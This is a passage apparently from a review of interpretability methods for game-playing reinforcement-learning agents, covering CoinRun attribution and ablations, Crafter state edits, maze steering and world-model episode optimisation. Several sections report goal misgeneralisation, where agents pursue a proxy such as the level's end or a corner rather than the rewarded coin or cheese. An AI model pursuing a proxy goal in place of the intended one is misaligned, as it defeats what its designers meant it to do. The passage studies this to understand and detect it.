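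They tested clips of Ms. Pac-Man agents trained for 200, 400 or 2,000 games. In the first experiment, 40 people saw clips of two agents and chose the one they would want to play for them. They picked the better agent more often with HIGHLIGHTS than with clips from the start of a game, which had made the best agent look reckless. The advantage over randomly chosen clips was smaller, and among individual pairs of agents it was significant only for the 400-game and 2,000-game pair. In a second experiment with 48 people, both versions of HIGHLIGHTS did better than random clips, and the varied version helped most when people compared the two weakest agents, whose skill was hardest to tell apart.

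These results concern how well an agent plays. A person might notice that one agent eats more ghosts without being able to predict what either would do in a new maze. People's confidence also did not reliably match their accuracy, perhaps because they did not know what the clips left out.

Unlike a generated screen, a clip shows states that actually occurred and what the agent did next, so viewers don't have to wonder whether a second network invented something in the image. But the selection of clips depends on the agent's own Q-values, and Amir and Amir point out that a poor agent may rate different states as important than a person would. For example, if low oxygen hardly affects the Seaquest agent's Q-values, the gaps between them will be small in the moments before it suffocates, and HIGHLIGHTS may leave those moments out. A search for critical states relies on the same gap and could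 miss them for the same reason.

*Know your Trajectory* (Clifford, Jay and colleagues, 2025) ranks whole episodes. Each episode's score is the average, over all its steps, of the gap multiplied by a measure of closeness to the goal. That measure is the value of the current state divided by the value of the final state. In LunarLander, the five highest-scoring episodes earned an average reward of 207 and took 319 steps. When episodes were ranked by the gap alone, the top five earned 117 and ran to the 1,000-step limit. In Acrobot, a simpler task of swinging up a jointed pendulum, the difference was about one step in 70.

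They then went through the best episode step by step, forbade the agent's original action at each point, and let it continue from there. Every alternative they tried in LunarLander earned less, but this does not explain how the agent found the better path. The episodes came from all stages of training, so the top ones show the agent's best play rather than its typical play. When all the episodes came from a fully trained agent, they were too similar for the ranking to reveal much.

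Real episodes are enough to expose flaws that occur in ordinary play, such as running out of oxygen. A generator is worth the extra effort mainly for situations the agent has rarely or never met, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road, but it also has the fewest examples of those. Each generated screen shows a single moment, and later work on a CoinRun agent with memory optimised whole episodes instead.

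### Editing a state exactly

Researchers with access to the game's internal description of each state can change one item and leave the rest unchanged. *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024) includes such a comparison for a Seaquest agent. When the researchers removed half of the oxygen bar, the agent stopped diving and stayed on the surface. This tests the oxygen meter's effect on the agent much more directly than a collection of optimised screens does, although it covers only one state.

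Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, made such edits across many states of Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft in which a player needs an iron pickaxe to collect a diamond. They made four versions of each state, with and without the diamond and with and without the pickaxe, and read the agent's value estimate for each. The version with both had the highest value in 95.6% of cases, compared with 25% if the order were random. They left out states where the agent could have made the pickaxe on the spot, since a diamond would be valuable there even without the pickaxe.

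Other edits gave similar results. In 99.3% of cases, the agent valued a state more with a ripe plant, which it can eat, than with an unripe one. In 82.3%, nearby water added the most value when the agent was low on both water and health. Naderi and colleagues conclude that the agent has learned a model of its world. The tests do show that its estimates depend on the right combinations of items. But an agent that had only learned to associate a diamond and an iron pickaxe with reward would rank the states in the same order, without predicting any future events. The researchers also chose which rules to test, so they could confirm what they expected the agent to know but were less likely to discover anything unexpected.

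The strangest behaviour appeared in ordinary episodes. In 69% of 10,000 episodes, the agent ended the game by walking into lava. Each new achievement is rewarded only once, so little reward remains late in an episode. Losing a unit of health brings a penalty of 0.1 and regaining it brings a reward of 0.1, but the agent gives later rewards less weight, with a discount factor of 0.99. Losing a unit and regaining it ten steps later therefore lowers the agent's total discounted reward by about 0.01, while walking into lava ends the episode without a penalty.

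The value estimates fit this account, as 72% of the states just before the agent entered lava had negative values. Food, water or energy was also nearly exhausted in 99% of them, so the agent was close to losing health. After Naderi and colleagues added a penalty of 2 for dying, the agent stopped walking into lava and collected diamonds more often.

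## A CoinRun agent: the objects it recognises and the goal it follows

Editing a game's state shows what an agent's value estimate depends on, but not how the network computes it. In 2020, Jacob Hilton, Nick Cammarata and colleagues examined the network of an agent that plays CoinRun, a simple platform game. They identified several kinds of object that the network recognises, then changed its weights so that it largely failed to detect some of them. Their work did not settle whether an agent that recognises the coin also tries to reach it, a question that later experiments with similar agents raised.

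*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun to measure how well agents handle levels they did not see in training. The character starts at the far left, and a single coin, the only source of reward, lies at the far right. Buzzsaws, moving enemies and lava pits lie in between, and touching any of them is fatal. A program generates the levels, so there can be far too many for an agent to memorise.

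Hilton's agent has no memory and sees one frame of 64 by 64 pixels at a time, so the game paints two small squares in the top left corner whose shades show how fast the character is moving. The network has five convolutional layers, which apply their channels at every position in the frame, followed by layers of ordinary neurons. It ends in nine outputs for the policy and one for the value. After about 2 billion steps of training, the agent failed about one level in 200. Since the coin is the only reward, the value is roughly the agent's estimated chance of completing the level, reduced slightly for delay. With a discount factor of 0.999, a coin 100 steps away counts for about 90% as much as one within reach.

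### Clouds of colour

Activation maximisation produced usable pictures only for the network's first layer, and featureless clouds of colour for later layers. The method had already failed on Atari agents, so Hilton and colleagues tried many variations of both the method and the network's training, but none noticeably changed the pictures. They shifted the image by larger and smaller amounts between steps, penalised extreme colours, optimised directions as well as single channels, and tried to exaggerate the activations that a real frame had produced. They changed the training by generating new graphics for the game's objects, adding noise to the frames and, briefly, using images designed to mislead the network.

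They attribute this to how little visual ability CoinRun demands. The game has few graphics, so a network can recognise a buzzsaw from a small arrangement of pixels. This shortcut works on frames from the game, but activation maximisation searches all possible images, where almost anything can trigger the shortcut.

Real frames support part of this explanation, because many directions in the network had dataset examples that clearly showed the same kind of object. Those directions were therefore meaningful within the game, even though the search could not depict them. The attempt with new graphics fits the explanation less well, because greater visual variety should have made the shortcuts less useful. Hilton and colleagues reply that simple shortcuts could still solve the modified game. That may be true, but it leaves no clear way to test how much variety would be enough.

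### Dividing the value estimate at a hidden layer

Dataset examples show what a channel responds to, but not whether the response affects the agent's estimate. Hilton and colleagues therefore combined them with attribution, which they applied to the activations of the third convolutional layer, which has 32 channels, rather than to the pixels. Features in the other layers were much harder to interpret.

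Let a be the list of activations in this layer, and F(a) the value that the rest of the network computes from them. The simplest attribution multiplies each activation by its gradient, but this can miss a contribution that has levelled off. Suppose a coin channel has an activation of 4, and the value rises by 0.1 for each unit of activation up to 2, then stays constant. The gradient at 4 is zero, so this method attributes nothing to the channel, although the channel has raised the value by 0.2.

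Integrated gradients avoids this by averaging the gradient while all the activations grow together from zero to their actual levels:

attribution of i = aᵢ ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂aᵢ(αa) dα

In the example, the gradient is 0.1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the average is 0.05. The attribution is 4 × 0.05 = 0.2, which is correct. The scores of all the activations add up to F(a) − F(0), the difference between the actual estimate and the estimate with this layer set to zero. Hilton and colleagues approximated the integral with ten points along the path.

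Zero is a convenient starting point, and the value estimate there was about the same size as the average estimate. But the agent may never see a frame that sets the whole layer to zero, and a different starting point would give different scores.

### From 32 channels to a few named directions

The result is a separate score for every channel at every position in every frame, which is too much for a person to read. Hilton and colleagues reduced it with non-negative matrix factorisation. They collected the scores from a few thousand frames in a large table X, with one row for each position in each frame and one column for each channel. The method looks for two smaller tables, W and H, that contain no negative numbers and satisfy

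X ≈ WH

Each row of H is a direction, and W gives the amount of each direction in every row of X. For example, if the rows of X are (2, 4, 0), (1, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 3), two directions, (1, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 1), describe them exactly. The first row is twice the first direction, the second row equals it, and the third is three times the second direction. Because there are no negative numbers, directions can't cancel each other, which often makes them easier to interpret.

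However, attributions can be negative, since a buzzsaw usually lowers the value. The researchers therefore put the positive and negative scores in separate rows and removed the minus signs. Most of the resulting directions consisted largely of a single channel, so the method mainly picked out the most important channels.

To name a direction, the researchers looked at patches of real frames that activated it strongly. In one frame, four directions corresponded to buzzsaws, coins, enemies moving left, and the character or enemies moving right. They gave each direction a colour and overlaid the scores on the game, so that a viewer could see what was good or bad for the agent throughout an episode.

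The names are approximate. The coin direction also responded strongly to the speed square in the top left when the character was running right at full speed. Hilton later pointed out that another direction, "buzzsaw obstacle or platform", often responded to platforms without a buzzsaw, even though all its dataset examples contained buzzsaws. Dataset examples can mislead in the same way as optimised images because they show only what a direction responds to most strongly.

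### Coins and buzzsaws that were not there

The researchers looked for errors by finding moments when an action turned out much better or worse than the agent's estimates implied. At one, the value jumped from 95% to 98% for a single frame because the coin direction was responding to a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, which happened to be next to a wall. At another, the value dropped from 94% to 85% because the network mistook the crouching grey-blue character for a buzzsaw.

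Hilton and colleagues call these hallucinations. Neither lasted long enough to change what the agent did, but they show how the method can explain a wrong value estimate. The same display also helped explain why the agent failed some levels. In one, a moving enemy briefly hid a buzzsaw while the character was in mid-air. The agent had no memory, so it could not take the hidden buzzsaw into account, and by the time the buzzsaw reappeared the collision was unavoidable. The researchers selected these failures by hand, so the examples do not show how often the display can explain a failure.

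### Removing a direction from the network

If a direction really detects buzzsaws and the agent relies on it, removing it should make the agent run into buzzsaws. To remove a direction v from a list of activations a, the researchers subtracted the part of a that lies along v:

a′ = a − (a·v / |v|²) v

If v = (3, 4) and a = (5, 0), then a·v is 15 and |v|² is 25, so the part of a along v is 0.6 × (3, 4) = (1.8, 2.4). Subtracting it from a leaves (3.2, −2.4), which has no part along v, since 3 × 3.2 − 4 × 2.4 = 0. Hilton and colleagues built this subtraction into the weights of the next layer, so it applied at every position in every frame.

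They made one edit for buzzsaws and another for enemies moving left, and tested each version on 10,000 levels. They also tested the original network in a game with invisible buzzsaws. The table gives the percentage of levels that the agent failed, by cause.

| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several causes or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
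| Buzzsaw direction removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy direction removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original network, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The buzzsaw edit made fatal collisions with buzzsaws about 34 times as common and barely affected other failures. The second edit also increased collisions with enemies moving right, perhaps because enemies can turn round. These results are much stronger evidence than the coloured displays, because the researchers predicted a specific change in behaviour. The results also show that directions chosen for their effect on the value estimate mattered to the policy.

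But the buzzsaw edit caused only about 39% of the increase that invisible buzzsaws did, so the network must have had other ways to detect them. The researchers repeated the editing but could not raise this share above roughly half without damaging the agent's other abilities. A picture of the direction they had named would therefore show an important part of the network's buzzsaw detection but leave out another large part.

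Both edits concerned hazards. The same test would have been less informative for coins, because an agent that couldn't see the coin might still collect it by running to the end of the level.

### Does varied training make a network easier to interpret?

Hilton and colleagues noticed that readable directions were concentrated in the layer that detects objects, while earlier and later layers were harder to interpret. They also noticed that CoinRun varies the arrangement of objects far more than its graphics or rules. This led them to the diversity hypothesis, that a network usually develops readable features at a given level of abstraction, such as that of whole objects, if and only if its training examples vary enough at that level. An agent can memorise a few layouts, but to handle many it needs detectors that work in any layout.

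They tested this by training agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels, with two networks for each number of levels. Two of the researchers then rated the eight main directions in each network without being told how many levels it had trained on. The results in the table are averages over the two networks, and the ratings are also averaged over the two researchers.

| Training levels | New levels completed | Directions rated interpretable |
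|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20.0% |
| 300 | 67.3% | 12.8% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14.4% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35.0% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68.1% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 84.7% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 83.8% |

In an agent trained on 100 levels, the estimated value rose smoothly through each level, as if the network had memorised how many steps remained. Many of its directions responded to irrelevant background objects. All the agents completed over 99% of their training levels, so differences like these would not have shown up in their training scores.

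The trend is clear, but the ratings were subjective. For one of the networks trained on 100 levels, one researcher rated 52.5% of the directions interpretable and the other 8.75%. The raters could guess something about the number of levels from how smoothly the value rose, and they stopped rating once they thought the trend was clear. Hilton and colleagues call the results primarily illustrative and the hypothesis "highly unproven". The experiment changed only the number of levels, so it cannot separate the effect of more varied training levels from the effect of playing new levels better.

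If the hypothesis is right, studies of agents with little training variety need particular care. *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Pandev, 2025) compared heat maps for five CoinRun agents trained on only ten levels, so the results may not apply to agents that can handle new levels.

### Moving the coin

In Hilton's training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, so an agent could collect it either by looking for coins or by running right. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained new agents with the coin in that position and then placed it at random. The agents still dodged enemies and obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues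 a different goal from the one its reward was meant to teach.

The agents did collect some of the moved coins, though possibly by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) compared a standard agent with a program that chose at random between running right, jumping right and moving down to the right. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and the program in 55.50%. An agent can evidently collect more than half the coins without responding to them, and the trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at staying alive.

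Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, which estimates how often an agent would miss a coin it could not see. Their agents missed the coin somewhat less often than this, even when it had always been at the end of the level during training. The coin may therefore have had some effect on their movements, though it was plainly not their main goal.

Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made agents much more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the original failure, and found that an agent whose training coins were spread over the last 20% of the level learned to collect coins placed anywhere. The most likely reason is that running to the end no longer guaranteed the reward. In ordinary training, running to the end and going for the coin earned the same reward in every level, so even hundreds of millions of steps gave agents no evidence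 to tell the two strategies apart.

### Why a coin detector is not a goal

Langosco and colleagues also examined the value estimate. They compared 950 frames from different stages of a level, with and without a visible coin. The coin made no discernible difference at any stage, but the estimate was much higher near the end of the level. Heat maps based on gradients highlighted the wall at the end at least as much as the coin.

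This suggested that the agent might be aiming for the wall, so the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times, and each time it went through and kept going right without stopping or coming back, even though its value estimate was highest just before the wall and fell afterwards. The policy and value outputs share their early layers, but the agent chooses its actions from the policy alone, so an explanation of the value estimate can suggest the wrong goal.

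Naderi and colleagues found that their Crafter agent also uses an indirect cue, its inventory, to estimate value. The agent has no memory of which achievements it has already earned, and each is rewarded only once. In 89.1% of the pairs of early and late scenes they tried, replacing an early-game inventory with a late-game one lowered the value estimate in both scenes. Like the wall in CoinRun, the inventory helps predict reward but isn't what earns it. The cue works well in ordinary play because a full inventory usually means that little reward is left.

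A network can use a coin as evidence that the level is nearly over. Hilton and colleagues had noticed this difficulty when some attributions had an unexpected sign. They imagined a value estimate that should rise by two percentage points when the end of the level comes into view, where there is always both a coin and a long wall. The network could add one point for each, or add three for the coin and subtract one for the wall. These two versions give different estimates only when one object appears without the other, which never happened in training. Even if the network adds three points for the coin, its policy may just be to run right.

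Langosco's agents trained for 200 million steps, a tenth as many as the network that Hilton and colleagues had studied, and on a slightly different version of the game. Langosco's team therefore also ran Hilton's network in their altered game. That network also ignored the coin, apart from running into it by accident, and Hilton's attribution tools generally no longer gave the coin a positive score.

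Hilton agreed that the agent was best described as trying to reach the end of the level, but questioned what the attributions showed. The altered game lacked the speed squares that his network had learned to use, so its frames were unfamiliar in more ways than the coin's position. The researchers had also used the altered game to choose the most important directions, so they might have missed a coin direction that still had a weaker effect. A lower score could also mean that the direction responded less to a coin in an unusual place, or that later layers made less use of the response. Hilton suspected a mixture. The evidence about where the agents run is good, but what happens to the coin signal inside the network is less clear.

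### Cheese in a maze

An agent in a maze can also learn to seek a place instead of an object. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. Letting the cheese appear in a larger area during training helped, but the agent relied on location until that area was quite large. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a similar maze to study training that limits an agent's worst-case regret, the gap between the reward it earns and the most it could have earned.

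An agent can also pursue something that is only a means to its goal. In another maze, an agent needed keys to open chests and was rewarded only for opening chests. Langosco and colleagues trained it in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, then tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. It went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it even tried to reach the keys shown in the inventory display.

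In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues looked inside one of Langosco's agents, which had been trained with the cheese anywhere in a five-by-five area in the top right of the maze. They examined about 5,000 mazes in which the paths to the cheese and the top-right corner separated. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so it had clearly not learned only to head for the corner. Three distance measurements predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The agent went for the cheese more often when the cheese was close in a straight line, even after the researchers controlled for path length. They conclude that the agent has several goals and that the maze affects which one it follows.

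They then looked at a layer with 128 channels, each producing a 16-by-16 grid of activations. By moving the cheese and watching the grids, they found 11 channels that seemed to track it. To test this, they ran the agent in one maze but replaced the activations of those channels with activations from another maze. The agent's most likely action at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The first figure need not be close to 100%, since the agent may make the same move for two different cheese positions. The second should be zero if the channels carried only the position of the cheese, so they must also carry some other information.

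Mini and colleagues set one of the layer's 32,768 activations, a single point in one channel's grid, to a high value, and the agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure the effect, they took the geometric mean of the probabilities of the actions along the path to the target. For a path of two steps with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4, this is √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. In 13-by-13 mazes without cheese, the average over all targets was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Placing actual cheese at the target worked better, so the network had other cheese-seeking mechanisms that they had not found. Targets far from the route to the top right corner were harder to reach.

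In a second kind of intervention, the researchers ran the network on the same maze with and without cheese and took the difference between the two lists of activations. Subtracting this "cheese vector" during play made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it did not make it more likely. Adding a vector for the top right corner made the agent more likely to head there, while subtracting that vector had no effect. Subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as hiding the cheese from the network. The subtraction may therefore change what the agent recognises instead of the goal it follows, if the two can be separated in such a network at all.

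When the researchers changed the signal for the cheese's position, the agent's destination changed with it. This is better evidence about a goal than finding a coin detector. But the 11 channels do not explain why the agent sometimes chooses the corner, and other mechanisms limit how far anyone could rely on these channels to control the agent.

### Predicting goals from training

Langosco and colleagues had also trained a maze agent to reach a yellow line, then given it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, following colour over shape. But one agent's preference may be an accident of its training run. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tested the choice with 100 agents, trained from different random starting points in a simpler and faster version of the maze.

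Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether an agent's training history predicts which unfamiliar objects it will pursue. They trained 108 agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Twelve agents had the same goal object throughout, while the others had a second stage of training, usually with a different goal object. They then placed each agent in mazes with two objects and counted how often it reached each one first. They tested 276 pairs of objects, with 100 episodes per pair. The objects included a colour and two shapes that no agent had seen in training.

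They tested whether one score for each object could account for an agent's choices. In this model, the probability of choosing A over B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A))

If A scores one point more than B, the agent should choose A about 73% of the time. If B also scores one point more than C, the agent should choose A over C about 88% of the time. No set of scores would fit an agent that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three-quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object the agent would choose more often in each remaining pair. The predictions were right 89.73% of the time, although the agents had never had to choose between two goals during training.

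Shape usually influenced the agents more than colour, the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues had seen in their yellow-line agent. Goals from the first stage also persisted after the second, so an agent that had first learned to seek one shape still favoured it even when the second goal had a different shape. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and learned less about the new feature. In that case, reversing the order of the stages could change its final preferences considerably.

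Brown and Young used these patterns to build a model that predicts an agent's choices from its training history alone. The model tracks a few numbers that represent what the agent values and updates them at each stage of training to increase the reward. Its predictions were accurate, including for kinds of training history they had not used to fit the model.

The experiment used small mazes and simple objects, so it is unclear how well the model would work for more complex goals. The experiment also relies on the agents' choices and does not identify the parts of the network that produce them, so a consistent set of scores might reflect something like Mini's cheese-tracking channels or many separate mechanisms that happen to favour the same objects.

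## A CoinRun agent with memory: optimising whole episodes

Running past a coin takes many frames, so a single optimised frame cannot show an agent doing it. Lee Sharkey and his collaborators tried to optimise whole episodes instead. This seems to be the closest attempt to extend DeepDream from single images to behaviour. The group included Jack Koch and Lauro Langosco, who had also worked with Sharkey on the moved-coin experiment.

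The evidence for optimising whole episodes is thin. It comes from a slide deck by Chiswick and colleagues, which Sharkey presented, and an unfinished draft article, *Saliency as causality*. The draft is missing its statistics, so it describes what the researchers saw but not how large or reliable the effects were. Their agent plays CoinRun, like the one in *Understanding RL Vision*, but it also has a hidden state.

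### Why the gradient stops at the screen

The draft uses a light switch to illustrate the problem. If an agent presses a switch and a light comes on, its action has activated its visual neurons. But no connection inside the network leads from the action to those neurons, because the effect travelled through the room. Gradients generally cannot pass through a game's program, so they can lead from a visual neuron back to the current frame but not to the action that changed it.

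Suppose the state is a single number s and a memoryless agent always takes the action 0.5s. The environment adds the action to the state:

s₁ = s₀ + 0.5s₀ = 1.5s₀

s₂ = s₁ + 0.5s₁ = 2.25s₀

If the first state, s₀, rises by 1, the state two steps later, s₂, rises by 2.25, because each step multiplies the change by 1.5. A differentiable simulator provides this gradient. Without a simulator, the only available gradient is that of each action with respect to the state at the same step, which is 0.5. No gradient links s₀ to s₂, so a search cannot use gradients to find how changing the start of the episode would affect what happens later.

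A hidden state gives the gradient another path, but the gradient along that path alone can be misleading. Suppose the agent remembers the first state, s₀, and its second action is 0.5s₁ + 0.2s₀. The gradient through memory is 0.2. The full effect of s₀ on the second action is 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.2 = 0.95, of which 0.75 passes through the environment.

### Memory held in the environment

Some agents rely on their environment for memory. In *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2021), Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues trained two agents in a T-shaped maze with a wide corridor. A grass tile at the start meant the reward was at the left end, and a sand tile meant it was at the right. The agents could see only one tile in each direction, so the cue was out of sight by the time they had to turn. One agent had a hidden state and the other had no internal memory, yet both nearly always turned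 the correct way.

The researchers suspected that the memoryless agent was walking along the wall on the reward's side and using the nearest wall as a reminder. To test this, they showed each agent the cue, then pushed the agent to the opposite wall partway down the corridor. The table gives the estimated probability that each agent still reached the reward.

| Situation | Agent with internal memory | Agent without |
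|---|---|---|
| Grass, no push | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| Sand, no push | 99.6% | 97.7% |
| Grass, pushed to the right-hand wall | 99.6% | 10.7% |
| Sand, pushed to the left-hand wall | 99.6% | 0.4% |

Nobody could have told the two agents apart by their success in ordinary play. The result also means that a simulator must be very accurate. If a small error moves the simulated agent from one wall to the other, it erases the agent's memory, and the agent will turn the wrong way for a reason unrelated to its network.

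Martin, Mince and colleagues define this kind of memory formally in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (2026). They call an observation an artifact if it guarantees that the agent observed another particular thing earlier. For example, a reader who sees a folded page corner knows that she has already seen that page unfolded. They prove that a history containing an artifact can be shortened by at least one observation without making the next observation harder to predict.

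They then trained agents to find a goal on a 13-by-13 grid, with or without a visible path. Simple agents with 16 weights per action that could see the shortest path earned more reward than agents with 64 weights that could not. But a path drawn by the experimenters isn't the agent's own memory, and it may just make the task easier. A further experiment is more convincing because the agent left its own trail, which gradually faded. An agent with a trail could again match a larger agent without one, but the result was statistically significant at only one of the sizes tested.

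### Putting the agent inside a simulator

Rupprecht and colleagues had used a variational autoencoder to produce single frames. Sharkey's group built one that produces whole episodes. Its decoder contains the agent itself and a recurrent network that simulates the game. The group kept the agent's weights fixed while training the simulator, so that the agent they wanted to explain would not change. After training, they generate and optimise an episode as follows.

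1. Choose a latent vector z, which sets the episode.
2. Let the simulator draw a frame.
3. Give the frame to the agent, which updates its hidden state and outputs an action and a value.
4. Give the action to the simulator, which draws the next frame. Repeat until the episode ends.
5. Compute the target from the whole episode, follow its gradient back through all the frames, and adjust z.

To test whether the simulator responded to the agent's actions or only replayed typical episodes, the researchers replaced the trained agent with an untrained one, and then with a program that always jumped right. They report that the game remained roughly realistic in both cases, which suggests that the simulator had learned at least some of the game's rules.

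The slides show searches for several targets.

| Target | What the search increases |
|---|---|
| High value | The agent's value estimates during the episode |
| Falling value | The value in the first half minus the value in the second |
| A chosen sequence of actions | Agreement between the agent's actions and the chosen ones |
| One hidden unit | The unit's activation |

A single frame cannot show a fall in the agent's value estimates. If the estimates in a four-step episode are 0.9, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2, the average falls from 0.9 in the first half to 0.3 in the second, a drop of 0.6. An episode that is hopeless from the start has low values throughout, so its drop is close to zero. Maximising the drop should therefore find episodes in which the agent first predicted success and then ran into trouble. Optimising for a chosen sequence of actions, such as moving backwards throughout, could show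 what sort of level makes the agent behave unusually.

### Hidden units, directions and a swap

When the researchers optimised episodes for single units in the hidden state, they could not tell what most of the units encoded, even though the episodes were realistic. They compare this with findings from neuroscience, where neurons involved in a task often respond to several features of it.

They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of activations varies most. If two units always rise and fall together, one direction can describe both. The researchers thought episodes optimised for these directions looked more meaningful. But readers can't check the interpretation, because the draft has the letters "XYZ" where it should list what the directions represent. It also calls them "ICs", an abbreviation that normally means the components found by a different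 method. Activations may also vary a lot along a direction that has little effect on what the agent does.

To connect the directions with actions, the group used gradients as attribution scores. In one simulated episode, the agent jumped over a buzzsaw at the 20th step. According to the scores, both the buzzsaw on the screen and the "buzzsaw" direction in the hidden state contributed to the jump. The draft treats such scores as evidence of causes, but they do not show what would happen if the buzzsaw disappeared, or whether the real game would respond in the same way.

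The researchers' best test was an intervention. Whenever the agent's hidden state was about to move in the "buzzsaw" direction, they moved it in the "box" direction instead. The draft gives no formula, but a simple version would be

Δh′ = Δh − (Δh·b)b + (Δh·b)c

where Δh is the change in the hidden state, and b and c are the buzzsaw and box directions, each of length 1. If b = (1, 0), c = (0, 1) and Δh = (3, 1), the new change is (0, 4). The 3 units of "buzzsaw" have become 3 extra units of "box".

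Boxes, unlike buzzsaws, are safe to land on. After the swap, the agent reportedly jumped onto buzzsaws much more often, as expected if the directions were named correctly. This is a more specific prediction than that the agent would play worse overall. But the draft gives no failure rates and mentions no control in which the researchers swapped unrelated directions. They also seem to have observed the effect in simulated episodes, so they would need to repeat the swap in the real game.

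A second swap is harder to interpret. The draft says that the agent jumped into chasms more often when the researchers replaced the direction for a chasm containing an island with the direction for a plain chasm. That should make the agent treat islands as chasms, but the draft's explanation is that the agent expected to land on an island. The description may have the two directions the wrong way round.

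### What the simulated episodes leave out

The simulator made visible mistakes. For example, play sometimes continued after the agent reached the coin, even though the level should have ended. A search for extreme values will favour any such error that raises the target, so an episode with an unusually high value might show something impossible in CoinRun.

The researchers also made the backgrounds black to make the game easier to simulate. Episodes with black backgrounds can't reveal errors like the one Hilton's agent made when it briefly mistook a shape in the background for a coin. CaveFlyer, a game with more complicated dynamics, seemed too difficult for a simulator of this size, though the group never finished training one.

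The simulated agent took only its most likely action at every step. Suppose an agent samples its actions from its policy, and at each of five similar moments it jumps with probability 0.6 and runs with probability 0.4. The simulation would show five jumps, but the agent would produce that sequence only about 8% of the time (0.6⁵). Rare but dangerous behaviour could therefore be missing from the simulation altogether.

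### Do newer world models help?

Researchers now usually call this kind of learned simulator a world model, and they have built much better ones. In *Jasmine*, Mahajan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained one for CoinRun in under nine hours on a single graphics processor, whereas an earlier open version had taken more than 100 hours. They write that the sequences their model generates "faithfully simulate" the game. These improvements make Sharkey's project much more practical to repeat, but several obstacles remain.

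Their model learned from sequences of 16 frames, which is shorter than the episode with the buzzsaw jump. All the sequences came from an agent acting at random, so they may include few of the situations a skilled agent reaches. *Exploration-Driven Generative Interactive Environments* (2025) compares CoinRun simulators trained on data from random and trained agents, which is one way to address this. The model also builds each frame from discrete codes over 25 sampling steps. A discrete choice has no ordinary gradient, so a search like Sharkey's would need an approximation or a different kind of model. Mahajan and colleagues also tested a diffusion model, which uses continuous numbers and gave better results, but it also needs 25 steps per frame.

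A model that scores well in training can still generate poor episodes. Mahajan and colleagues found that two versions of their model had similar training losses, but the sequences from one of them deteriorated. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) tested models on robot videos and found that differences in quality appeared mainly late in long sequences. Models can now generate richer scenes than CoinRun's, but errors still build up, which matters because optimising an episode depends on its last frames as much as its first.

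A simulator also has to preserve whatever the agent stores in its environment. The world models in *Joint World Action Models through Differentiable Trajectory Optimization* (2026) use at most three previous latent states, normally five actions apart, so they might lose track of an object that has been off the screen for longer than that span. According to the survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), current world models more often continue a sequence than respond to each new action the way a real simulator does.

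Following gradients through a learned simulator is well established. Dreamer, the agent in *Dream to Control* (2019), improves its play by passing gradients back through imagined episodes, and *Joint World Action Models* trains an action generator through a world model whose weights stay fixed. These methods use the gradients to improve behaviour, whereas Sharkey's group used them to explain an agent that no longer changed. Another survey, *World Models* (2026), warns that this way of training is very sensitive to the simulator's accuracy. Schmidt, Gonzalez Laiz and colleagues (2026) also point out in *world2vec* that a model can support good control without reproducing the environment faithfully. Their own model is meant to stay accurate over long predictions, but controlling an agent well would not be enough to show that it is suitable for explaining one.

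*Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024) tests how much a simulator's accuracy matters. The researchers ran trained agents for five steps in a learned model of Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, to predict the agents' next five real actions. With an accurate model, the predictions were very good. They became much less reliable when the researchers used a smaller model, which let a box pass through a wall, or made the game partly random. The researchers suggest that a poor simulator shows the agent states it never met in training, so it behaves differently. The experiment supports running a fixed agent in a simulator, but only for five steps from ordinary states. A search for extreme episodes would need the simulator to stay accurate for more steps and in unusual states.

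No published study seems to have repeated Sharkey's full procedure with a newer world model. *Outcome-Guided Counterfactuals for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Yeh, Sequeira and colleagues, 2022) describes a related method, which trains a latent space to represent both an agent's observations and the outcomes of its behaviour, then uses gradients to find a plausible observation that would go with a different outcome. This connects a situation to its consequences but doesn't show the actions in between.

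### Decoding imagined states

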